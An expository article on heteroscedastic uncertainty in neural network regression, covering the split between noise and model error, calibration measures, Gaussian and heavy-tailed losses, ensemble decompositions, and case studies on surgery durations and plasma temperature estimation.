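# Heteroscedastic uncertainty and the difficulty of individual examples

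## Basic ideas of noise, difficulty and calibration

Heteroscedastic uncertainty is uncertainty whose size changes from one input to the next. In machine learning, the phrase usually refers to a model that outputs, for each input, a prediction and an estimate of how widely the true answer may scatter around it. This estimate matters when someone has to act on the prediction. For example, software that tracks a moving car weights each new position estimate by its variance, so a wrong variance makes the track less accurate. A prediction can be wrong because the answer varies by chance or because the model handles that particular input poorly, and a single figure for uncertainty tends to mix the two.

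Guessing ages from photographs involves both noise and difficulty. In *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained neural networks on APPA-REAL, a set of 7,591 face photographs with about 38 human guesses of age for each. The networks had one output for the average guess and another for the standard deviation of the guesses. The second output was trained directly on human disagreement, which most datasets do not record. The predicted variance hardly changed as the training set grew, staying at about 18 years squared, a standard deviation of 4.2 years. Even with all the training data, the networks missed the average guess by 8 to 9 years. Little of that error can be noise, since the average over 38 people has a standard error of only 0.3 years.

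The mix of human disagreement and network uncertainty also differs from face to face. The researchers estimated the network's uncertainty by running several versions of it and measuring how far the predictions spread. For an elderly face, both the human disagreement and the spread were large; the training set contains few old people. For a child, people disagreed but the spread was small. For a young adult, both were small. These are single photographs picked as illustrations, and a small spread does not show that the predictions are right. The set does not include a face that people agree on and the network gets wrong, which is the case where noise and difficulty are easiest to confuse.

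### Noise, and what counts as noise

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, writes an observed target as a true function plus noise:

y = g(x) + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ²

Noise is homoscedastic if its variance σ² is the same for every input, and heteroscedastic if the variance depends on the input, σ²(x). Laser range-finders have heteroscedastic noise because their error grows with distance. Guesses of a person's age are also heteroscedastic. Each photograph used in *Apparent Age Estimation Using Ensemble of Deep Learning Models* (2016) was judged by more than ten people, and the standard deviation of their guesses rose with the age of the face.

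Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and a better model using the same inputs could not remove it. The word comes from the Latin for dice-players, as Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) note in *Unified uncertainty calibration*. In Valdenegro-Toro's example, repeated measurements of a table with a ruler give different readings. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge, comes from the model's own shortcomings, and more data or a better model could reduce it. For example, a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat will fail on many cats until more cats are added to the training data.

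Later papers often cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, as the introduction to this distinction, but usage still varies. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz tie epistemic uncertainty to how unusual an input is. In their example of a classifier that separates cows from camels, a blurry animal raises aleatoric uncertainty and a picture of a screwdriver raises epistemic uncertainty. Under that definition, an ordinary-looking cow that the model misclassifies would have almost no epistemic uncertainty. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, give a broader definition that suits the study of difficulty better. They define aleatoric uncertainty at x as the variance of y given x, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else that makes the prediction uncertain.

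Noise in this sense always depends on which variables the inputs include. The roll of a die is pure chance if nothing is measured, but Gruber and colleagues point out that it becomes a physics problem, with no noise, if the die's exact position and rotation are known. Any variable missing from the data creates noise in the same way. Suppose the inputs cannot distinguish two equally common groups, one with an average target of 40 and the other of 50, each with a variance of 9. The variance given the inputs is then 9 + 25 = 34, because each group's average lies 5 away from the overall average of 45. A model cannot reduce the 25 unless the group variable is added to the inputs, which would leave only the 9 as noise.

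The statistician Karl Pearson was already writing about heteroscedastic data in 1905. According to Gruber and colleagues, the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" were first used for two views of probability, as stable frequency or as degree of belief, and by the 1990s analysts were applying them to uncertainty in models. In 1994, David Nix and Andreas Weigend trained a neural network to output a variance as well as a mean, using a loss function derived from the Gaussian distribution. In *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) trace the method now popular in deep learning to that idea.

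### What an expected error consists of

A residual is the observed target minus the model's prediction. If a network predicts an age of 54 for a face and a rater guesses 62, the residual is 8 years. It is impossible to tell from that residual alone how much comes from noise in the rater's guess and how much from the network's error.

Averages can separate them, at least on paper. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, on fresh data each time, and comparing all the predictions for one input x with all the targets that could occur there. The expected squared error then splits into three parts, a result that statisticians call the bias-variance decomposition:

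expected squared error at x = noise variance + squared bias + model variance

The noise variance is the variance of y given x. Bias is the difference between the average prediction over all training runs and the true mean of y given x. Model variance is the variance of the predictions across those runs.

In an invented example, raters estimate the ages of two faces. Their estimates for face A average 60 with a standard deviation of 4 years, so the noise variance is 16. Five training runs of a network give predictions of 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 for this face. The average prediction is 54, which is 6 years too low, so the squared bias is 36. The predictions have a variance of 8 around their average. The raters disagree far more about face B, but the network's predictions are only a year off on average and nearly the same in every run.

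| | Noise variance | Squared bias | Model variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 16 | 36 | 8 | 60 |
| Face B | 55 | 1 | 4 | 60 |

The typical error on either face would be 7.7 years, the square root of 60. A better model could remove 44 of those 60 squared years on face A, but almost nothing could reduce the error on face B.

Those 44 are epistemic and have several sources. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide the bias into approximation error, which remains even for the best model of the chosen kind, and estimation bias, which comes from finite training data and from training methods designed to keep a model from fitting every detail. They divide the variance into a part due to the particular sample of training data and a part due to randomness in training, such as the starting weights. A shift between training and test conditions adds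 a fifth source. The usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the spread between trained models, as in the age study. It leaves out the bias, so on face A it would capture at most 8 of the 44.

The decomposition is hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true average target at a given input. Having thirty-eight guesses per photograph, rather than a single label, comes close to providing it.

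Example difficulty is how hard one input is for a given learner, by some stated measure such as its error rate or the time the learner takes to get it right. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, stress that difficulty scores depend on the rest of the training data, the model and the training algorithm. A logistic regression and a large convolutional network would score the same images very differently. In their experiments, the scores of as few as eight well-chosen images could tell one network architecture from another. Scores also varied between runs of a single architecture, generally more so for the harder images. Noise variance does not change with the learner, but it does make an example difficult by any measure that counts errors, as with faces A and B, which tie at 60.

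### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency. For a classifier, this means that among all answers with a confidence of 0.7, 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n predictions:

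ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses expected calibration error, a measure from a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) works through an example with nine images of cats, dogs and toads and five equal-width bins, the lowest two of which are empty.

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
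|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

The gaps, weighted by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9, give an ECE of about 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same predictions give 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which of two adjacent bins includes the one prediction at exactly 0.70.

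Because of the 2017 paper, researchers assumed for some years that deep networks were normally overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) then reported that some families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so deep networks are not inherently overconfident.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't show which of its predictions are wrong. Pavlovic imagines ten images, seven of them cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero because it is right 70% of the time, but its confidence is the same for every image and so doesn't help to find the three mistakes.

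*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated classifier gives a group of patients a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. Yet the group could consist of two equal-sized subgroups, one in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The classifier's average squared error, counting cancer as 1 and no cancer as 0, is then 0.24. Of this, 0.16 is what the paper calls grouping loss, the penalty for giving one score to people whose true risks differ. The other 0.08 is chance that remains once the subgroups are known, and calibration error contributes nothing. So two thirds of what looks like randomness in these patients comes from the model giving both subgroups the same score, and a check of calibration over all patients would not detect it. Multicalibration, which requires calibration inside many subgroups at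 once, is one response. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in real pre-trained networks for images and text, notably when test data differed from training data.

*Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) compares predicted variance with squared error, because regression has no accuracy to compare with confidence. The paper calls a model calibrated if, for every predicted variance, the inputs given that variance have a mean squared error equal to it. For example, inputs with a predicted variance of 16 should have a mean squared error of 16. To compute a summary score, the researchers sort inputs into bins by predicted standard deviation and average the relative gap between predicted and actual error across the bins. A bin with a predicted error of 4 and an actual error of 8 has a gap of 100%.

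The always-cat problem also occurs here in another form. A model gets a perfect score of zero if it assigns every face the same variance, equal to the mean squared error over all faces. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the predicted standard deviations differ from input to input. An earlier definition, by Kuleshov and colleagues in 2018, was even weaker, requiring only that the predicted percentiles hold over the dataset as a whole. Levi and colleagues constructed a forecaster that satisfies that definition exactly even though it picks the width of each prediction at random.

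Comparing variance with squared error rules out random widths, but it still lets a model "explain away its errors using its variance", as *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) puts it. For example, a predicted variance of 60 is perfectly calibrated for both face A and face B. For face A, a variance of 16 would correctly describe the noise but would be badly calibrated, because the actual squared error is 60. Calibration therefore favours a figure that combines noise with difficulty. That figure is enough for someone who only needs to know how far off a prediction may be, but not for someone who wants to improve the model.

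### Noisy example or failing model

When a model outputs a high uncertainty for an example, the example may be noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or the model may be failing on it (epistemic uncertainty). The distinction affects what to do next, such as which examples to pay people to label. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which picking examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than picking at random, while adding those with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

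Jiménez and colleagues use an artificial problem in which the right answer is known everywhere. The input x runs from 0 to 1, the true function is sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)), and the noise variance is x⁴. Below x = 0.4 the function is hard to fit because it swings through more than seven full waves, but the data have almost no noise; at x = 0.2 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04. Above 0.4 the function is a gentle slope that is easy to fit, but the noise grows until its standard deviation nears 1.

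Each network in the ensemble was trained to output a mean and a variance. On the left side, the networks failed to follow the waves, and the predicted noise was high when it should have been close to zero. The spread between the networks, which should have been high where they fit poorly, stayed low. Anyone reading those two outputs would have wrongly concluded that the left side was noisy and that the model had learned it well.

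One toy problem cannot show how often this happens, and in the age study, where networks learned from recorded human disagreement, the noise estimate stayed steady as the training data grew. Researchers disagree about how far to trust estimates of epistemic uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues call current estimates "fundamentally incomplete" because no method has access to the bias. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues that classifiers' estimates can be trusted locally if the model meets a stricter condition, epistemic calibration. But it also includes a theorem that, under this condition, the spread of a model's predictions cannot encode its bias. Both papers therefore accept that the spread will not reveal a systematic mistake like the one the network makes on face A.

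## How a network learns to predict the noise in its targets

The age study's network had 38 guesses for each face, but a network that predicts house prices has only one sale price for each house. It can still learn a variance from its residuals. If its predictions are far too high for some old farmhouses and far too low for others, but nearly right for new flats, then a large variance for farmhouses and a small one for flats fits the sales better than a single variance for both.

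A mean-variance network predicts a mean and a variance for each input, and learns both from the same targets. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the de facto standard for estimating aleatoric uncertainty in neural network regression.

### The two outputs

In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend took an ordinary network with a hidden layer and one output for the mean, and added a second output for the variance. Researchers now call the part of the network that produces the variance the variance head. In the 1994 design, it had its own hidden layer, which received both the raw input and the hidden units used to predict the mean. Noise may depend on features of the input that don't affect the mean, and Nix and Weigend got worse results when the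 variance head had only the mean's features. In the version Valdenegro-Toro teaches, a shared trunk turns the input into features that both heads use.

A variance must be positive, but a network's raw output can be any number, so Nix and Weigend passed the raw output through the exponential function. An output of 0 then means a variance of 1, an output of 1.39 means 4, and an output of −2.3 means 0.1. The network is thus predicting the logarithm of the variance, s = log σ². Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, write the whole loss in terms of s to avoid dividing by a variance that has shrunk to zero. Another common choice is the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), where z is the raw output. It is also always positive, but grows almost linearly for large z.

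### The Gaussian loss and its best variance

Suppose that the targets at an input x scatter around the predicted mean μ in a Gaussian bell curve with variance σ². The probability density of an observed target y is then

p(y | x) = 1/√(2πσ²) × exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²))

Training looks for the outputs that make the observed targets as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of these densities. With r for the residual y − μ, and without the constant ½ log 2π, each example contributes

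loss = ½ log σ² + r² / (2σ²)

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL), with natural logarithms. The first term penalises large predicted variances. The second penalises errors, more heavily when the predicted variance is small. If σ² is the same for every input, the loss reduces to ordinary squared error.

For a residual of 2, three possible variances give these losses:

| Predicted variance σ² | ½ log σ² | r² / (2σ²) | Loss |
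|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 0.125 | 1.51 |

The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared residual, 4. A variance four times too small adds 0.81 to the loss, while one four times too large adds 0.32, so the loss penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

The network cannot match its variance to each residual, since it has to predict before it knows the target. What counts is the average loss over all the targets that could occur at x:

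average loss = ½ log σ² + E[r²] / (2σ²)

Here E[r²] is the expected squared residual at x. The derivative with respect to σ² is

1 / (2σ²) − E[r²] / (2σ⁴)

The derivative of the expected loss is negative when σ² is below E[r²], zero when they are equal and positive when σ² is larger. The best variance at an input is therefore the expected squared residual at that input. If residuals of −3, −1, 1 and 3 are equally likely at x, the best variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. The best variance equals the noise variance if the predicted mean is exactly right. Otherwise it also includes the squared error of the mean, which is discussed in the next section.

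The network approaches this value in small steps, one batch of examples at a time. The slope of the loss with respect to s is ½(1 − r²/σ²). With a residual of 2 and a predicted variance of 1, the slope is −1.5, so a training step raises the variance. With a predicted variance of 16, the slope is 0.375, so the step lowers it. Nix and Weigend pointed out that this works like training a separate network whose targets are the squared errors. They called these targets "invented" because nobody had to supply them. Nobody has to label examples as noisy or clean either.

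### Training in phases

Early in training the residuals reveal little about the noise, because the network has barely learned the mean. Inputs that it happens to fit first look quiet, while inputs that it has yet to learn look noisy and lose their influence on training. (A later section covers how badly this can go.) Nix and Weigend dealt with the problem by training in three phases:

1. Split the data at random into halves A and B. Hold the variance constant and train the mean on A with ordinary squared error, stopping when the error on B is lowest.
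2. Freeze the mean and attach the variance head. Train it to predict the squared residuals on B, and use A to decide when to stop.
3. Split the data again into two new halves, unfreeze everything and train both outputs with the full loss.

The swap in the second phase guards against overfitting. A network partly memorises the examples it trained on, so its residuals on A are smaller than they would be on new data. A variance head trained on those residuals would predict too little noise.

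Nix and Weigend tried this on an artificial problem. The true function was sin(3x) sin(5x), and the noise variance was 0.02 + 0.25(1 − sin(5x))², which ranges from 0.02 to 1.02. They trained on 1,000 points and tested on another 100,000. The average test loss was 0.882 after the first phase, 0.566 after the second and 0.462 after the third. The true function and noise variance would have given 0.441. On the same test points, 67.0% of the residuals were smaller than one predicted standard deviation, close to the 68.3% expected for a Gaussian. The predicted mean also improved overall, mainly where the noise was low, though it became slightly less accurate where the noise was high. The test was easy in one respect, because the noise was Gaussian, as the loss assumes.

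Brettin and Zanna (2026), in *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks*, use a shortened form of the first phase to warm up their mean-variance networks. During the warm-up, they fix the variance in the loss and penalise deviations of the variance head's output from that value, before switching to the full loss.

### Loss attenuation

Dividing by σ² also changes how the network learns its mean. An example with residual r pulls on the predicted mean with strength r/σ², so a residual of 2 pulls with strength 2 if the predicted variance is 1, but only 0.125 if it is 16. A high predicted variance therefore reduces the penalty for an error, which Kendall and Gal call loss attenuation. On inputs where the network has learned to predict high variance, any single target barely changes the predicted mean, which also limits the damage from wrong labels.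 The ½ log σ² term stops the network from predicting a high variance everywhere.

Nix and Weigend had already described the effect as weighted regression, in which noisy observations count for less. This weighting helps when large residuals come from noise, but if they come from examples that are merely hard, the network may stop learning those examples.

Kendall and Gal tested the loss on depth estimation, which means predicting the distance to every pixel in a single photograph. Their Make3D dataset had 400 training images and 134 test images, with true depths from a laser scanner. They used absolute instead of squared residuals in the loss because this usually worked better on images. Predicting the noise reduced the relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, compared with 0.176 for the best earlier result they listed. The root mean squared error hardly changed, from 3.92 to 3.93. A plausible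 reason is that the network predicted the most noise for distant points, which gave them less weight in training. Large errors at those points dominate the root mean squared error but count for less in the relative error, so reducing their weight would help only the relative error. Depth networks have changed a great deal since 2017, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

Kendall and Gal also trained on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D. As the training set grew, the root mean squared error fell from 5.76 to 3.87, but the average predicted noise variance stayed at about 0.5. They concluded that the variance head was measuring noise that more data could not remove. But a poor fit can also raise the predicted noise, as it did in the toy problem with the waves. When they gave the network trained on Make3D a set of indoor photographs unlike its training data, it predicted slightly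 less noise than on its own test images, 0.461 against 0.485, so a variance head alone does not detect unfamiliar inputs. The variance head adds almost nothing to the running time, whereas their method for epistemic uncertainty needed 50 passes through the network for each image.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

Very large residuals are extremely unlikely under a Gaussian, so a few outliers can greatly increase the fitted variance. Suppose that, of 100 residuals at similar inputs, 99 have a size of 1 and one has a size of 20. The mean squared residual is (99 + 400) / 100 = 4.99. The outlier raises the standard deviation from 1 to 2.2, which makes prediction intervals at those inputs more than twice as wide as the other 99 residuals require.

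The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its loss is log b + |r|/b, where b is a measure of width, and the best b is the expected absolute residual. In the example this rises only from 1 to 1.19. Student's t distribution goes further. It has a location, a scale σ and a third parameter, the degrees of freedom ν. Low values of ν give heavy tails, and high values bring the distribution close to a Gaussian. In its loss the residual enters through the term

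((ν + 1) / 2) × log(1 + r² / (νσ²))

The logarithm makes the penalty grow very slowly for large residuals. With every width set to 1, the parts of the three losses that depend on the residual come to:

| Residual | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t, ν = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 100 | 22.8 |

In *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025) built networks that output all three parameters of a t-distribution, so the heaviness of the tails can also vary with the input. One test used points along a straight line with noise that grew with x, and a tenth of the points had extra noise three times the usual size. Across the experiments, the t networks' 90% intervals were narrower than those of Gaussian networks with the same architecture and still covered the true values often enough.

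There is some evidence that the distribution matching the noise is not always the best choice. Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, added Gaussian, skewed or heavy-tailed noise to known functions. They expected the matching distribution to do best each time, but Student's t with ν fixed at 5 generally gave better predictions than a Gaussian whatever the noise. Their networks were Bayesian, meaning that they learn a distribution over weights, and the scale came from the spread of predictions across sampled weights. These networks had no variance head, so the finding may not carry over to mean-variance networks.

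All of these distributions are symmetric, which is a problem for quantities that cannot be negative. For example, a Gaussian with a mean of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 15 gives a 9% chance that an operation takes a negative amount of time. The gamma distribution allows only positive values and has a long right tail. The network outputs its shape k and scale Φ, both positive, which give a mean of kΦ and a variance of kΦ².

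Quantile regression does not require choosing a distribution. The network predicts percentiles directly and trains on the pinball loss. For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for a target one unit above the prediction and 0.05 for a target one unit below. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for each target above the prediction and increases it by 0.05 per unit for each target below. These changes balance when 95% of the targets lie below the prediction.

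Brettin and Zanna compared a network of this kind, which predicts 19 percentiles from the 5th to the 95th, with a Gaussian mean-variance network. They used satellite measurements of rainfall and daily maximum temperatures from 1,501 weather stations. The Gaussian described the temperatures fairly well. The quantile network did much better on rainfall, which cannot go below zero and has a long tail of downpours.

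Quantile networks, unlike mean-variance networks, can predict percentiles that cross, such as a 90th percentile below the 85th, which is impossible in a real distribution. Brettin and Zanna added a penalty for crossings, and on one artificial dataset this cut the share of inputs with crossed percentiles from over 25% to under 3%. A network with 19 percentiles also does not specify the distribution below the 5th percentile or above the 95th. A mean-variance network gives a value for any percentile, though in the far tails that value depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

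### Surgery durations as a measured case

Hospitals in the United States usually reserve an operating room for the average duration of the procedure, although some procedures vary far more in length than others. *Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression* (Ng, Gabriel and colleagues, 2017) uses records of 86,796 operations from one large health system, excluding those logged as shorter than five minutes or longer than a day. Among the 30 most common procedures, epidural injections were the shortest and varied least, while major burn surgery and exploratory abdominal surgery varied most.

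The networks used facts known before the operation, such as the procedure, the surgeon and the patient's age. For the constant-noise networks, the researchers chose the single variance that best fitted a separate validation set. The errors in the table are in minutes, and lower is better in every column.

| Method | Noise | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
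| Hospital's current method | Constant | 49.8 | 28.9 | 1.239 |
| Gaussian network | Constant | 43.5 | 23.9 | 1.110 |
| Gaussian network | Varying | 44.0 | 24.2 | 0.733 |
| Laplace network | Constant | 44.2 | 23.1 | 1.062 |
| Laplace network | Varying | 45.1 | 23.4 | 0.503 |
| Gamma network | Varying | 43.4 | 23.2 | 0.467 |

Letting the noise vary made the Gaussian and Laplace predictions slightly less accurate but lowered the NLL. For the Gaussian, the NLL fell by 0.38, which means the varying-noise network gave the actual durations a probability density about 1.46 times as high, as a geometric average over operations. For the Laplace, the ratio was 1.75. The shape of the distribution had a smaller effect. Among the networks with varying noise, switching from Gaussian to gamma lowered the NLL by a further 0.27. The table doesn't show how much of the gamma's advantage depends on varying noise,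 because there was no gamma network with constant noise.

Whether this helps a hospital depends on the relative costs of overruns and idle rooms. If a minute of overrun costs four times as much as a minute of an idle room, the cheapest plan is to reserve enough time for 80% of operations of that kind, and finding that 80th percentile requires estimating the spread. Ng and colleagues found that the gamma network gave the best trade-offs when the two costs differed. When the costs were about equal, the best plan was to reserve the median duration, and the Laplace network with constant noise did best.

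### A current use in fusion research

Physicists can measure the temperature of a fusion plasma by shining a laser into it and recording the spectrum of the light that the electrons scatter. A computer then tries many combinations of temperature and density, calculates the spectrum each would produce, and gives more weight to those that match the measurement. This analysis takes about 11 hours with a full physical simulation. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Mamada and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to 26 seconds by replacing the simulation with a mean-variance network trained on 1.34 million simulated spectra.

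The spectrum has 2,560 wavelength channels. The detector is much less sensitive at both ends, so the noise is far larger there than in the middle. The network predicts a mean and a log-variance for every channel, and the matching step divides each squared residual by its predicted variance, so a mismatch in a noisy channel counts for less.

Zhang and colleagues analysed 20 simulated measurements of a plasma at 6,000 electronvolts (eV), the unit physicists use for such temperatures. They compared the full method with the same network trained on squared error, and with two versions in between:

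| Variance in training | Variance in matching | Temperature error (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 105.2 |
| One prediction per spectrum | Constant | 88.3 |
| One prediction per channel | Constant | 85.8 |
| One prediction per channel | Predicted | 83.8 |

The error is the root mean squared difference from the true temperature. Modelling the varying noise reduced it by a fifth, or 21 eV, and the constant-noise network was only slightly faster, at 20 seconds. About 17 eV of the reduction came from the first change, to a network that predicted a single variance for the whole spectrum, which the matching step ignored. That part of the gain presumably came from a better predicted mean, which loss attenuation would produce. An error estimated from 20 runs is uncertain by about 16%, so the order of the three lower figures could be due to chance. All 20 runs used the same temperature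 and density, and the gain could differ in other plasmas or with real measurements.

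## Why predicted noise includes the model's own errors

A variance head learns from residuals, so a network that fits some inputs badly will predict extra noise for them, even if the data have none.

### The squared error inside the variance

Write m for the true mean of the targets at an input, μ for the network's predicted mean and σ² for the true noise variance. An observed target is y = m + ε, where the noise ε averages zero. The residual is then

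y − μ = (m − μ) + ε

and its square is

(y − μ)² = (m − μ)² + 2(m − μ)ε + ε²

Now average over all the targets that could occur at this input. The first term stays as it is, because neither m nor μ changes with the target. The middle term averages to zero because ε does, and the last averages to σ². The best variance under the Gaussian loss is the expected squared residual, so

best variance = σ² + (m − μ)²

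This also holds when the noise is not Gaussian, but only for targets the network was not trained on, because a network partly memorises its training examples.

Two inputs show the problem. For simplicity, suppose every training run gives the same prediction, so the error of the mean is all bias.

| | Noise variance | Bias | Squared bias | Best predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
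| Hard input | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both inputs get a predicted variance of 0.10. No model could do better on the noisy input, but a model that predicted the right mean would cut the typical error on the hard input from 0.32 to 0.1.

Correcting the mean would lower the loss more than raising the variance alone. At the best variance for a given mean, the average loss is ½ log(variance) + ½, which is −0.65 for the hard input with its current mean and would be −1.80 with the right mean. But the network may be too small to fit the true function, regularisation may keep its curve too smooth, or training may have stalled (the subject of the next section). Raising the variance is then the only way left to lower the loss.

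*Using Heteroscedastic Regression to Identify Model Bias*, an undated draft by anonymous researchers, tests this directly. The researchers fixed the predicted mean at 2x and trained only the variance. The data followed that line except between x = 2 and x = 3. In one version, the targets in that stretch lay x + 1 above the line, with no noise, so the best variance there rises from 9 to 16. In another, they lay a random amount between 0 and 3 above the line, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. The best variance is then 1.5² + 0.75 = 3, of which only a quarter is noise. In both versions, the variance network learned the combined error, as the formula predicts.

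The variance network has to be flexible enough to do this. When the researchers restricted variance networks to a straight line, on data with noise in only part of the range, most predicted roughly the same variance everywhere.

### A hard region and a noisy region

Jiménez and colleagues designed their artificial problem, with nearly noiseless waves on the left and a noisy slope on the right, to separate the model's own errors from noise in the data. They trained ensembles on 50, 100 and 500 points. On the right, the noise estimates improved as the data grew. On the left, the ensembles still predicted far too much noise even with 500 points. The researchers suggest that the data lie roughly evenly on both sides of the smooth curve that the networks fit, so the waves look like scatter around it.

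Meanwhile the networks' predictions moved closer together, around a curve that was still wrong. With 100 training points, the average bias over the test set was 0.147, or 0.022 squared, while the average variance between the networks' predictions was only 0.007. With 500 points, the squared bias was 0.010 and the variance was 0.004. The true gap between squared bias and variance is probably wider, because the average of squared biases is never smaller than the square of the average bias.

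Jiménez and colleagues found the same pattern with other methods. Every method with a low epistemic estimate on the left predicted too much noise there. Some Bayesian methods gave higher epistemic estimates, but the researchers attribute this to those methods failing to learn the function from so little data.

Their test on New York taxi trips is less conclusive. They trained an ensemble on 1% of about 1.2 million trips and compared its noise estimate with a reference from networks trained on all the trips. The ensemble's average predicted variance for the logarithm of trip duration was 0.1222, only 0.0004 above the reference, although the gap was larger where the ensemble was more biased. However, the reference also came from variance heads, so both estimates would include any error that remained after training on all the trips. The comparison can therefore detect only the inflation that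 more data would remove.

### Splitting an ensemble's variance

The standard way to separate noise from model error is to train several mean-variance networks from different random starting weights. The total variance of their combined prediction is

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

Valdenegro-Toro teaches this split, in which the first term is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic. The same formula works for a single network that randomly switches off some of its units on each pass, so that its predictions vary.

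Suppose the true mean at the hard input is 2.00 and five networks make these predictions, each with the best variance for its own mean:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 2.28 | 2.29 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.32 |
| Predicted variance | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.112 |

The predicted variances average 0.1002 and the predicted means have a variance of 0.0002, so 99.8% of the uncertainty counts as noise under this split. But the true noise variance is 0.01, about a tenth of the total.

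The split misses the bias because moving every prediction by the same amount does not change the spread of the predictions. If all five means dropped by 0.30, the ensemble would be right on average and the second term would still be 0.0002. Shared errors like this are likely, since the networks usually have the same architecture, training data and regularisation. The first term includes the squares of these errors and counts them as noise.

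An ensemble's spread can also miss much of the model variance, because networks trained on the same data differ only through randomness in training. Jiménez and colleagues measured the full variance on their artificial problem by drawing 20 fresh datasets and training ten networks on each. With 100 points per dataset, the predictions had a variance of 0.041, about six times the ensemble's 0.007. Training each network on a random 60% of one dataset did not help, giving an estimate of 0.006. They advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the error that a better model could remove, and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge.

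### How closely the two estimates move together

Most large tests of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty use classification, where a label has no variance, so researchers use entropy instead. Entropy is zero when a classifier is certain and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Researchers treat the average entropy of the individual predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and a term for the disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. The two add up to the entropy of the averaged prediction.

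Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, computed both terms for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two terms, which is 1 if they put the images in the same order, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

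Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also relatively rare in ImageNet and networks learn less about them. The researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two separate scores, the entropy of an ordinary classifier and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted photographs and was almost unrelated to human disagreement over labels. But the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared when they changed the severity.

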